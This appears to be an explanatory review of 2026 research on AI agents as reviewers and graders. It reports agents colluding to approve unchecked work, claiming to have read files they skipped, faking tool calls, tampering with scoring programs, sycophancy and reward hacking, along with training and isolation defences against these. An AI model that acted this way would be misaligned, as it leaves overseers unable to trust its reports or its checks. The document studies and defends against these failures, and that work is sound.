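AI reviewers can learn to approve work without checking it because the work usually turns out to be correct. In a game where pairs of AI agents checked each other, the agents first enforced a strict rule about evidence. Within ten rounds, nearly all pairs were breaking the rule, after the scoring repeatedly marked their rejections as mistakes. The habit often outlasted the rewards that produced it, but it ended when a researcher wiped the agents' memory. A training method has since almost eliminated the habit in one model, at least in cases where the evidence can never arrive.

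Peer verification, in which AI agents check and approve each other's work, is growing quickly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, traced 2.8 million proposed code changes to AI agents and found that AI tools had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of such cases rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. Humans may have reviewed some of the same changes, but AI agents are often the only reviewers. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and found that 61% of AI-written changes got no review and that AI agents were the only reviewers of 59% of the rest.

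### The game

Shi, Zhang and Yang designed the game. Luo and colleagues use it to train agents to follow the rule. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) uses it to find out what makes agents stop breaking the rule.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, both complete a task of their own, such as deciding whether a Python function has a bug, and the software logs every tool they use. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Each must base its verdict on the other's complete log, with nothing summarised. If the log hasn't arrived, the agent must reject the work.

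The log never arrives because it typically runs to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, and the messages have room for about 1,000. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to reject everything. Cahyono's version has even less room and uses only the Python tasks.

However, the scoring depends on accuracy, and both agents earn 10 points each time they correctly judge whether the work is right. Their instructions are to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, so the rule formally comes first. After each episode, they find out whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory.

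The researchers call it collusion when both agents accept without the logs, and it counts as evaluator drift if it lasts. The agents usually don't agree to it beforehand. Cahyono studied 15 pairs per model and found that explicit agreements preceded collusion in five Gemini pairs, four DeepSeek pairs and no GPT pairs. In the rest, each agent began accepting on its own. Shi and co-authors found at least one collusive episode in 93.6% of games across ten models, but none in the first episode.

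### What blind approval earns

Suppose Bob's work is correct 87% of the time, which is about how often the model in Luo and colleagues' experiments solved its tasks. If Alice accepts his work without the log, she has an 87% chance of earning 10 points, or 8.7 on average. If she obeys the rule and rejects it, she earns 1.3 on average. Approving unchecked work earns more on average than rejecting it whenever peers are right more than half the time.

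Bob also gains from Alice's blind approval, because both agents receive the points for both verdicts. Each agent earns 2.6 points per episode if both obey the rule and 17.4 if both approve everything. Unlike in a tournament, neither gains at the other's expense. As in the simplest tournament, though, Alice's gain from switching to blind approval doesn't depend on what Bob does, and here it is 7.4 points.

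Part of the problem is that a rejection means "the evidence is missing" under the rule but is scored as a claim that the work is wrong. There is no third verdict for "not checked". An agent that follows the rule perfectly will therefore have its verdict marked wrong in 87% of episodes.

An obvious remedy is to punish agents for approving bad work. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and an incorrect one lose 1, with an extra penalty of λ for accepting faulty work. When Bob's work is correct, accepting it earns 2 more than rejecting it. When it is faulty, accepting it earns 2 + λ less. If p is the chance that Bob's work is correct, rejecting pays better only when

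(1 − p)(2 + λ) > 2p, which means λ > 2p/(1 − p) − 2.

| Share of peers' work that is correct | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

As peers improve, the penalty has to grow without limit, because it applies only to faulty work, which becomes rarer, while approving good work without checking it still earns a reward. A very large penalty also makes training erratic, since a few penalized approvals then dominate the scores. Whoever sets the penalty has to know p, which differs between tasks and changes as the model learns.

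A fine for breaking the rule, by contrast, can stay fixed. In the original game, blind approval earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points more than obeying, which is always less than 10. A fine of 10 points for each approval without a log is therefore enough however good the peers are, provided someone can tell that the log is missing.

The incentive doesn't fully explain collusion, because the models that solve the most tasks don't always collude the most. Luo and colleagues scored the ten models from the original study on the same ten sequences of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%) and colluded in 82% of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved fewer tasks (83.5%) but colluded in 85% of episodes, while Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and colluded in 14%. Models evidently differ a lot in how consistently they follow a rule that lowers their score.

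### The note to self

The agents usually persuade themselves in writing to stop following the rule. In one game, an agent rejected its peer's work because it had no log, learned that this verdict was wrong, and then did the same again. By the fourth episode it had written in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted the work, this time receiving a score for a correct verdict.

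Luo and colleagues counted how often each step occurred in games played by Qwen3.6-27B, the open model they went on to train. After a rejection was scored as wrong, agents wrote a note relaxing the rule in 78% of cases. When they had written such a note, they accepted work without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% when they hadn't. After a blind approval was rewarded, they approved again in the next episode 98% of the time. More than half the agents had approved work without the log by the third episode, and all of them had by the sixth.

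The pattern is even stronger for Claude Opus 4.6. In the original study's records, all 100 agents running on it wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Agents that were still rejecting went on to accept in 97.2% of cases after such a note and never after any other kind.

These figures don't prove that the notes cause the approvals, since the same reasoning could produce both. Cahyono deleted the private notes of pairs that were already colluding, and collusion continued at rates of 66% to 100%, depending on the model. The notes may therefore help start collusion but do little to sustain it.

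### What makes them stop

Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted without the logs in two episodes, then restarted the same history many times with one thing changed. There were 15 histories for each of three models. This table gives the share of later episodes, usually four or five per run, in which both agents accepted without the logs:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
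|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents notified | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point fine, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point fine with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
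| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Stopping the reward did little to reduce collusion, even when every episode opened with a notice that the agents would no longer earn points. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. So the reward starts the collusion, but the agents can continue without it. When Cahyono changed the rule to allow summaries, nearly all of the agents that had mostly been rejecting accepted immediately, so they weren't just repeating their earlier behavior.

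The unexplained fine is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it looks. When the partner's work is correct, accepting it earns 10 points and costs 10, while rejecting it earns nothing, so the agent's own verdict is worth zero either way. Rejecting pays better only when the work is faulty, and in four episodes an agent may hardly have come across a faulty case. The audit message, which named the broken rule, had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a small one on the other two. (The decrease for Gemini could easily be chance.)

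Replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended collusion by definition if the newcomer refused to join in, and without a reward it always refused. The remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in most of its verdicts (73% for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini). The GPT and Gemini agents did so less often than they had with their old partners, so an honest newcomer may have discouraged them a little.

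While the reward was still in place, pairs with one experienced colluder returned to collusion faster than entirely fresh pairs began colluding, except for DeepSeek, whose fresh pairs all colluded quickly. Only Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often beside a colluder than agents in fresh pairs did (49% of verdicts against 22%). For GPT the figures were 40% and 31%, a difference that could be chance, and DeepSeek newcomers accepted equally often in both kinds of pair. The GPT and DeepSeek newcomers seem to have learned to accept from the scoring, as their predecessors had, rather than from their partners, and pairs with a colluder colluded sooner because one member was already accepting.

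The habit of colluding persists through the agents' memory, without any change to the model's weights, though where it is stored depends on the model. Deleting the record of past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna and roughly halved it for Gemini, but made no difference for DeepSeek. In a small test with five GPT histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Agents with full memory were still colluding in 72% of episodes up to ten episodes after the reward had stopped.

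Cahyono also lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, about the same rate as agents with no memory of colluding. Cahyono concludes that removing the cause ends collusion. The test shows that colluders will still reject work they can see is bad, but it doesn't show whether they would wait for the log before accepting good work, because all the work was faulty.

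The habit was also narrower than the word "collusion" implies. In another small test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no". The colluders had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes but never lied to protect their partner. They also accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of faulty work when the partner had admitted it might be wrong.

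Some of the persistence may be specific to these tasks. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, collusion continued in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward ended without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when a notice said the reward had stopped. Cahyono also saved only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might have stopped more easily.

### Paying for the evidence

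Wiping an agent's memory is an expensive cure, because memory is much of what makes an agent useful over a long job. Luo and colleagues leave the memory and the game's scoring alone and train the model with a separate reward, which the agents never see:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

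Without the log, accepting always earns less than rejecting, however likely the work is to be correct, so there is no penalty to adjust as peers improve. A correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without it, so an agent that rejects everything doesn't get the best score. Training includes games where the log can be sent and games where it can't.

Luo and colleagues give each of the hundreds of steps in a game its own reward. Each verdict gets the amount in the table, and a message gets the average of the rewards for the two agents' verdicts, because it can affect both. A private note gets the same reward as that agent's next verdict, so training can directly reinforce notes that excuse breaking the rule. Each step in an agent's own task gets +1 if the agent's answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

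If each game instead got a single score, a game with two proper rejections and one blind approval would score better than one with one proper rejection and two blind approvals. Training would then reinforce everything in the better game, including its blind approval. Comparing each step only with the same step in other games avoids this.

Researchers trained a small set of added weights for Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each, then tested the model on ten new sequences of ten episodes in which the log couldn't be sent. Collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, and blind approvals fell from 72.5% to 5.5% of individual agents' verdicts. Across games where the log could and couldn't be sent, agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. A modest loss is still possible, since the 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 5.2 percentage points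 to a gain of 4.0.

The trained agents faced more pressure than the untrained ones, because they kept rejecting work and the scoring marked them wrong more often (164 times, against 50). They wrote notes relaxing the rule after 32% of these setbacks, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. They also mostly ignored such notes, accepting work unchecked in the next episode only 9% of the time. Rewording the rule, or halving or doubling the message limit, didn't make them start accepting unchecked work again.

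When Luo and colleagues left out the reward for solving the agent's own task, four rounds of training reduced collusion in six-episode games only to 25.0%, compared with 8.3% for the full method. The agents also solved fewer of their own tasks, at 80.8% compared with 86.7%. The same weights are used for solving tasks and reviewing, so training only on reviewing can make an agent worse at its own tasks. Luo and colleagues did not run a matching test that rewarded verdicts for outcomes instead of evidence. That part of the method is supported by a convincing incentive calculation but not by an experiment.

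They also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted blindly in 8.5% of verdicts, against 72.5% for an untrained agent with an untrained partner. Its behavior didn't spread to its partner, which still accepted blindly 69.0% of the time. The partner may have influenced the trained agent, since every blind approval by the trained agent came in an episode where its partner also approved blindly. But the training remained effective even with a partner that was cutting corners and earning points for it.

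### An impossible rule

Cahyono partly blames a badly designed rule and calls the acceptance of summaries a reasonable adaptation. If a company told its reviewers to read a document that nobody could send them, sensible reviewers would find a workaround. Cahyono sees the real problem in agents that continue after they know the reward has stopped.

But agents also skip the check when they could do it. In the games where the complete log could be sent, Luo and colleagues' untrained agents accepted without it in 47.5% of verdicts. In some of these cases, the log had arrived in a slightly different format. A more lenient comparison gives 35.0%.

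Agents also skip checks when they work alone. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for each model to handle all of them at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

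Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates don't apply to reviewing in general. The agents also got no feedback between jobs, so this isn't drift. But it does show that an AI reviewer can sign off on things it hasn't read even without being given an impossible rule.

### If the work is usually right

In the games without room for the log, the untrained agents' approval carried no information about whether work was correct. They accepted 72.5% of all work, including faulty work that made up 10.5% of the total. Most of the work they approved was correct, but about 14% was faulty, compared with 13% of all work. Someone who relied on their approval would have done no better than with no reviewer, but would have been more likely to feel reassured.

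The trained agents' strictness also causes problems. In the same games, they rejected 94.5% of the work, and by the paper's figures, 82% of all their verdicts were rejections of correct work. A company using these agents would get almost nothing approved until it fixed the message limit. This is probably a better failure than approving unchecked work, because somebody would notice it.

The trained agents caught more faults, but their overall rejection rate overstates the improvement. Luo and colleagues report that the share of faulty work the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%. Most of that increase comes from games where they rejected nearly everything. Where the log could be sent, calculations from the paper's figures show that they rejected 8 of 26 faulty pieces before training and 13 of 28 after, a small improvement based on few cases.

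The reward may explain why. Once the log has arrived, the agent earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, which is an outcome reward again. An agent that asked for the log, ignored it and accepted would earn 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average, while perfect checking would earn 1. Reading the log therefore gains the agent at most 0.26, and less as peers get better. Luo and colleagues have trained agents to insist on seeing the log, but their reward gives agents much less incentive to study it.

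### Evidence that a program can check

The method also needs an automatic way to tell whether the evidence arrived. Luo and colleagues cut the log into pieces of 50 characters and require at least 99% of them to appear word for word in the messages. This is easy to compute but a little crude. In games where the log could be sent, over a third of the trained agents' apparently blind approvals followed a complete log in a format that the program didn't recognise. Many real standards would be much harder to check this way, such as whether a reviewer who received the test results thought about whether the tests were any good.

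A similar approach has worked for agents that search for answers to questions. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer made a small model more accurate on all seven benchmarks. On one benchmark, though, the share of its correct answers that had support in the search results fell from 84.0% to 42.9%, because the model increasingly answered from memory. Under this kind of reward, searches that find the evidence get credit only to the extent that they lead to more correct answers, so they get very little if the model can guess well.

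Liu and colleagues adjusted the credit for searching and for answering separately, by no more than 10%. On average across the benchmarks, 93.4% of correct answers had supporting evidence, compared with 76.9% under the ordinary reward, and accuracy also rose. Their check is also mechanical, since it looks for the right answer in the text the search returned.

Agents under pressure may forge the evidence. Smyth and colleagues report that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Luo and colleagues therefore want evidence that agents can't alter, such as digitally signed tool outputs. An operator could also collect a random sample of logs directly, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

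Another option is to let the reviewer collect the evidence. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for agents that operate a computer. After an agent finishes, the judge can send a second model to inspect the machine, for instance to open a saved file. Training rewards the judge most for a correct verdict without an inspection, and penalizes a mistake more if the judge didn't inspect. On desktop tasks, the trained judge's verdicts matched the true outcome 74% of the time when it couldn't inspect the machine and 82% when it could inspect it twice.

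This reward still depends on the outcome, and it favours skipping the check when the judge can be right without it. That was fairly safe here because success was far from certain. The agent that Wang and colleagues later trained with this judge could initially solve only 44% of its tasks, even with four tries at each. If the agents it graded succeeded 99% of the time, the judge could earn nearly the maximum reward by approving everything without checking.

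## Should the grader be trained alongside the model it grades?

Training a grader alongside the model it grades can work well if the correct verdicts come from somewhere else, such as tests. It is risky if the grader's own verdicts are the reward, especially when one model does both jobs, because the model can raise its score by grading more leniently. Freezing the grader prevents this, but the model can still learn to fool it.

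Suppose a second model reviews the functions that the company's coding model writes, and its verdicts determine which ones earn reward. The company can keep the reviewer's weights fixed or retrain it as the coding model changes. Either way, the company can run the reviewer on a separate computer that the coding model can't reach.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
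| Reviewer frozen | Changes in the reviewer's standard | Work that exploits the reviewer's fixed mistakes |
| Reviewer trained alongside | A reviewer that falls behind new tricks | A reviewer that becomes lenient, or work that becomes trivially easy to judge |
| Reviewer out of reach | Edits to the reviewer, its tests or the recorded score | Work that fools the reviewer |

### Saying yes to everything

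Programs can't check many of the instructions people give models. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the share answered yes. In the version that needs the fewest resources, one model both writes the response and answers the questions about it.

Suppose the instruction asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", and the model's response uses that word. An honest grader would give it two-thirds. The model can raise this to full marks by removing the word, or by answering yes to the third question anyway. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and R(y) the score it gives that response. Its expected score is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all responses, and a small change in its weights alters that sum by about

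Σ R(y) Δπ(y) + Σ π(y) ΔR(y).

The score can rise during training because the writer produces high-scoring responses more often, or because the grader gives the same responses higher scores. If the grader is frozen, only the first can happen. When the writer and the grader share weights, both kinds of increase count equally towards the score.

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model, on its own verdicts. Over 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. They call this always-yes collapse, in which the grader answers yes to nearly everything. Good and bad responses then earn the same reward, so training no longer favours the good ones.

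The fix gives the model some independent information about what a correct verdict looks like. The model trains by grading labelled examples, along with recent responses on which its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. It also answers each question several times, and is penalised for answering yes about responses that failed the checklist as a whole. With these changes, the model reached 77.0% on IFEval after 100 steps, 3.1 points above where it started. But the run was a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so the fix might only have delayed the problem.

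Frozen outside graders worked much better. With the larger model GPT-OSS-120B as a frozen grader, the score reached 85.0% after 500 steps, compared with 88.9% when a program checked the instructions exactly. A frozen copy of the original Command R7B neither helped nor hurt, leaving the score at 73.8% after 200 steps. Freezing the grader was therefore enough to avoid the collapse here, but the improvement came from a better grader.

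### Making the work easy to judge

A model and a grader trained together can also fail when the grader's verdicts are correct. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. The model earned one reward for writing programs that passed tests, and another for giving each program in a pair a score close to its test result.

An empty program earns nothing for the writer, but the grader can easily tell that it is wrong. If the model would probably have failed a problem anyway, it loses very little by handing in nothing, and its grading becomes more accurate. Singh and colleagues call this the empty solution loop. The company might not notice the loop from the reviewer's record, which would show more and more correct verdicts as the coding model handed in blank files.

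To fix this, Singh and colleagues train the grader only on pairs with at least one correct program. A blank program next to a correct one is still easy to judge, but the model now has to solve the problem at least once to benefit. A second rule stops the grader from scoring every program 0.5, which on a scale from 0 to 1 would be halfway right every time. The grader gets no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the correct score.

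The trained model solved more problems at the first attempt than one trained only to write programs, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three sets of coding problems. Both models had the same total number of attempts during training. The gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the pairing rule contributed.

*V1* also provides evidence for training the grader during the run. Training the grader on programs the original model had written beforehand gave worse results on every benchmark than training it on the model's current programs. Sharing weights is therefore not always harmful, as PROVE also showed.

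### Fooled or drifting?

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of frozen and shared graders. It uses an image generator that can also judge whether an image matches its prompt. The judge was a frozen copy in five runs and shared the weights being trained in another five. GenEval and DPG-Bench are independent tests of how well images match their prompts.

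| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval score | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change in DPG-Bench score | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Chance of ranking a good image above a bad one, before and after | 81%, 81% | 81%, 63% |

The last row is a form of trend scoring, because the judge scored the same images at every checkpoint. The shared judge's scoring drifted. The frozen judge's scoring did not, but it was still fooled, and the GenEval score fell about four-fifths as much as it did with the shared judge. The images still looked normal but stopped matching their prompts. In one case, a white truck became a van.

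The shared grader's verdicts changed because training changed the weights it shared with the generator, even though the training method didn't directly reward it for raising its scores. Blocking that direct incentive therefore isn't enough to keep a shared grader's standard fixed.

It is unclear why a frozen judge did so much harm here and none in *Soft-SVeRL*. Specific checklist questions may leave fewer mistakes to exploit than one overall judgment does, or 200 steps may have been too short for the harm to appear.

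A frozen judge can also become less reliable as the work changes. The correlation between Chen and Pan's frozen judge and a panel of outside graders fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. Retraining the judge on its own verdicts helped only briefly, and by less each time. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of systems that grade robots, explains that training moves the work towards cases the grader gets wrong, so a one-time correction stops working after the next round of training.

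Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same problem in school mathematics. A model answered problems, judged its own answers and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. To find out whether the judge had become more lenient, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to grade the answers. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

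Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is nearly always right has little room to inflate its score.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading worked much better, cutting false approvals from 72% to about 1%. Because the judge has to solve each problem itself, this method works only on problems it can solve, which were about 93% of them here.

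### Which mistakes do the damage?

A frozen grader will always make some mistakes, and some matter more than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model against several deliberately weakened graders and used an exact grader to record the true score of every attempt. The model had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request, naming the features that mattered. There were only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program could compute the exact explanation.

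The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. The table shows its score after 150 steps and lists both results where the researchers did two runs.

| Grader used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only how many of the relevant features the model named | 0.692 |
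| Checks only whether "allow" or "block" is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Works from a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

Two of these graders could not penalise irrelevant features, and the model learned to list more of them. In one explanation it named eight features when only three mattered. The grader that checked whether the features were enough gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. This kind of failure is dangerous because training appears to be going well.

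The grader that checked only the decision trained the model poorly for a different reason. The model almost always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps all its attempts earned the same reward and it learned nothing. Training with a grader that made frequent random errors also left the model worse than it started, but that grader's scores were even lower than the true ones, so someone watching them would probably have noticed.

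The grader with the missing rule got many scores wrong but did no clear harm, because it usually scored the better of two explanations higher, and GRPO and similar methods learn mostly from such comparisons. The language model was also a good teacher. At first it scored the explanations too high, but it rarely scored a worse one above a better one.

The company could therefore test the reviewer before training by giving it pairs of functions whose quality is already known and counting how often it prefers the worse one. In Arunkumar and colleagues' version of this test, the grader that checked whether the features were enough made this mistake 21% of the time, while the one that checked only the decision did no better than chance. Combined with a short trial run and a check on whether the grader was generally too generous, the test predicted what kind of failure would follow.

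The size of the damage is much less certain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, using the grader that checked whether the features were enough led to a loss of between 0.017 and 0.096 points compared with using the exact one, down from 0.218 in the original experiment. The loss appeared in all ten repeat runs and was clearly larger than chance in seven. Generous graders did more damage than harsh ones at the same rate of misranking, and the researchers recommend erring on the harsh side. However, being harsh on honest work also does harm, as the false alarms in Wong and colleagues' experiments showed.

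### A frozen verifier that only gives advice

A frozen verifier is safer if its verdict isn't used as the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used one to comment on a model's attempts at hard mathematics problems. The model revised its work after each comment. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so convincing the verifier that a wrong answer was right would have earned it nothing.

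Wu and Raghunathan first had to train a verifier that could find real errors. A model often misses the flaw in a plausible solution but can find it when shown a correct one. So they had a model write feedback with the correct solution in view, and trained a copy to give the same feedback without seeing that solution. Then they froze the copy and used it to train the model it grades.

That model had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Training with feedback raised its success rate on the first attempt, before it had received any comments, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest ones. The same amount of additional ordinary training produced no gain.

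Most of this improvement probably came from practice at revising, though. Across both problem sets combined, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the model criticised its own work. The gap was wider after 20 rounds of revision, with success rates of 43.3% and 39.4%. Even the model that criticised itself had no incentive to approve every answer, because its reward still depended on the answer key.

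### Rewarding an opponent for cheating

A company can also look for a grader's weaknesses before relying on it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rewards one model, the Hacker, for getting high scores from a frozen grader without being detected. A second model, the Auditor, learns to distinguish the Hacker's responses from genuinely good ones. It uses the grader's internal activity, which carries more information than the final score.

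The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it to adjust the reward in ordinary training:

adjusted reward = R × A^γ,

where R is the original reward and A is the Auditor's estimate of the chance that the response is genuine. If γ is 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with A = 0.2 keeps only 4%. The Auditor can therefore make some mistakes and still leave honest work with the higher reward.

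These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length of response, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |

The model also solved slightly more coding problems with the Auditor than without it (38.4% versus 37.1%). Retraining the original grader on the Hacker's responses reduced code gaming only to 32.3%, so the Auditor did more than supply useful examples. Still, the model gamed code almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

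Hacking carried over from one task to another. A Hacker trained only on code saw its sycophancy rate rise from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was never rewarded for sycophancy. A Hacker trained on sycophancy gamed code 28.3% of the time, up from 4.2%.

Detection carried over less evenly from one kind of cheating to another. Beigi and colleagues measured it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect padded responses, and one trained on padding could detect sycophancy, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 between code gaming and either of these. In training, an Auditor that had learned from sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one that had learned from code reduced it to 19.6%. A grader tested against only one kind of cheating could therefore protect poorly against another that the same training encourages.

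The Auditor could also become outdated, since it is frozen while the model it checks keeps changing. The researchers expect it to keep working because the Hacker tried harder to evade it than an ordinary model would. Their results support this for the runs they tried, but a model trained for much longer could still find a way to evade the Auditor that the Hacker missed.

### Locking the grader away

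An agent that can edit files may be able to tamper with the grader instead of fooling it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents trying to improve small machine-learning models in a workspace that also contained the scoring program. The instructions asked for a better score and didn't mention tampering. The agents tampered with the scoring in half of the episodes.

Atinafu and Cohen then calculated the score with a clean copy of the program kept outside the workspace. Successful tampering fell from 50% of episodes to zero. The median running time rose by 25–31%, but by only about 2% in a control where the agent made no changes. Most of the extra time seems to have come from repeated evaluations as the agents edited their work.

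The 50% tampering rate may not apply to other agents. The study used TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small and old by 2026 standards. It also pooled equal numbers of episodes from two agent designs, so the 50% rate might mean that one design always tampered and the other never did.

When only the scoring program was locked, a scripted attacker could still read the held-out answers during training in every episode. Blocking access to the answers instead still let the attacker change the scoring program. With both protections in place, neither attack succeeded in any of 120 episodes per model.

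Separation is harder when the grader has to run the agent's code. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), the BenchShield analysis found that a separate environment would close most of the routes it modelled in four of seven areas, but some would remain when the grader ran the agent's code. The paper therefore proposes keeping the answers outside the environment where that code runs.

Even a perfectly protected grader can approve bad work. Locking the company's tests wouldn't have stopped the fast coder, who never edited them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes different defences for the two problems. Beam's developers graded code in a separate environment and removed files that might reveal the solution. A second model then examined code that had passed, and anything it identified as a successful hack received no reward.

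### How much outside checking is enough?

Several of these fixes depend on evidence that the model can't influence, and a small amount of it may be enough. Chen and Pan repaired their image generator by letting the shared judge change for the first 250 steps, then freezing it and having outside graders score about one image in 16. This worked better than having them score every image, on both benchmarks and with both generators they tried. The frozen judge seems to have provided useful detail as long as the outside scores corrected its errors.

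*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that improved at first under its own evaluations, then became sharply less accurate as its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Moya and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, labels from auditing some responses can reduce hacking and improve correctness at the same time. They confirmed this in simple decision problems.

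None of these studies establishes how much checking is enough in general. A company that checked 1% of its functions might find too few examples of a rare trick to correct the reviewer. The checks should also be hard to predict, as the surprise visits in Gujarat were, because a model that could tell which functions the company would check could learn to do honest work only on those.

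## Does it help to forbid, punish or openly permit gaming?

All three can help, but each leaves a different problem. Newer models game less often when told not to, especially if they can also report a broken task. Penalties can almost eliminate gaming when the detector is accurate, but often fail when it isn't. Permitting gaming during training seems to stop it from leading to worse misconduct, though the model may keep gaming.

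### Asking the model not to cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test of plain requests. METR gave OpenAI's o3 a programming task called Optimize LLM Foundry and added one of four instructions to the prompt. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the rates:

| Added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
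|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs. The test could have missed a small effect, but it probably would have detected a halving of the hacking. Misunderstanding of the user's intention doesn't explain the result very well. When METR showed o3 one of its hacking plans from another task and asked whether it matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

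*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found that instructions had less effect than expected, whether they told models to follow the rules or explicitly banned hacking. (Threatening to replace a model that lost also mattered less than expected, unlike the elimination rule in the meme market.)

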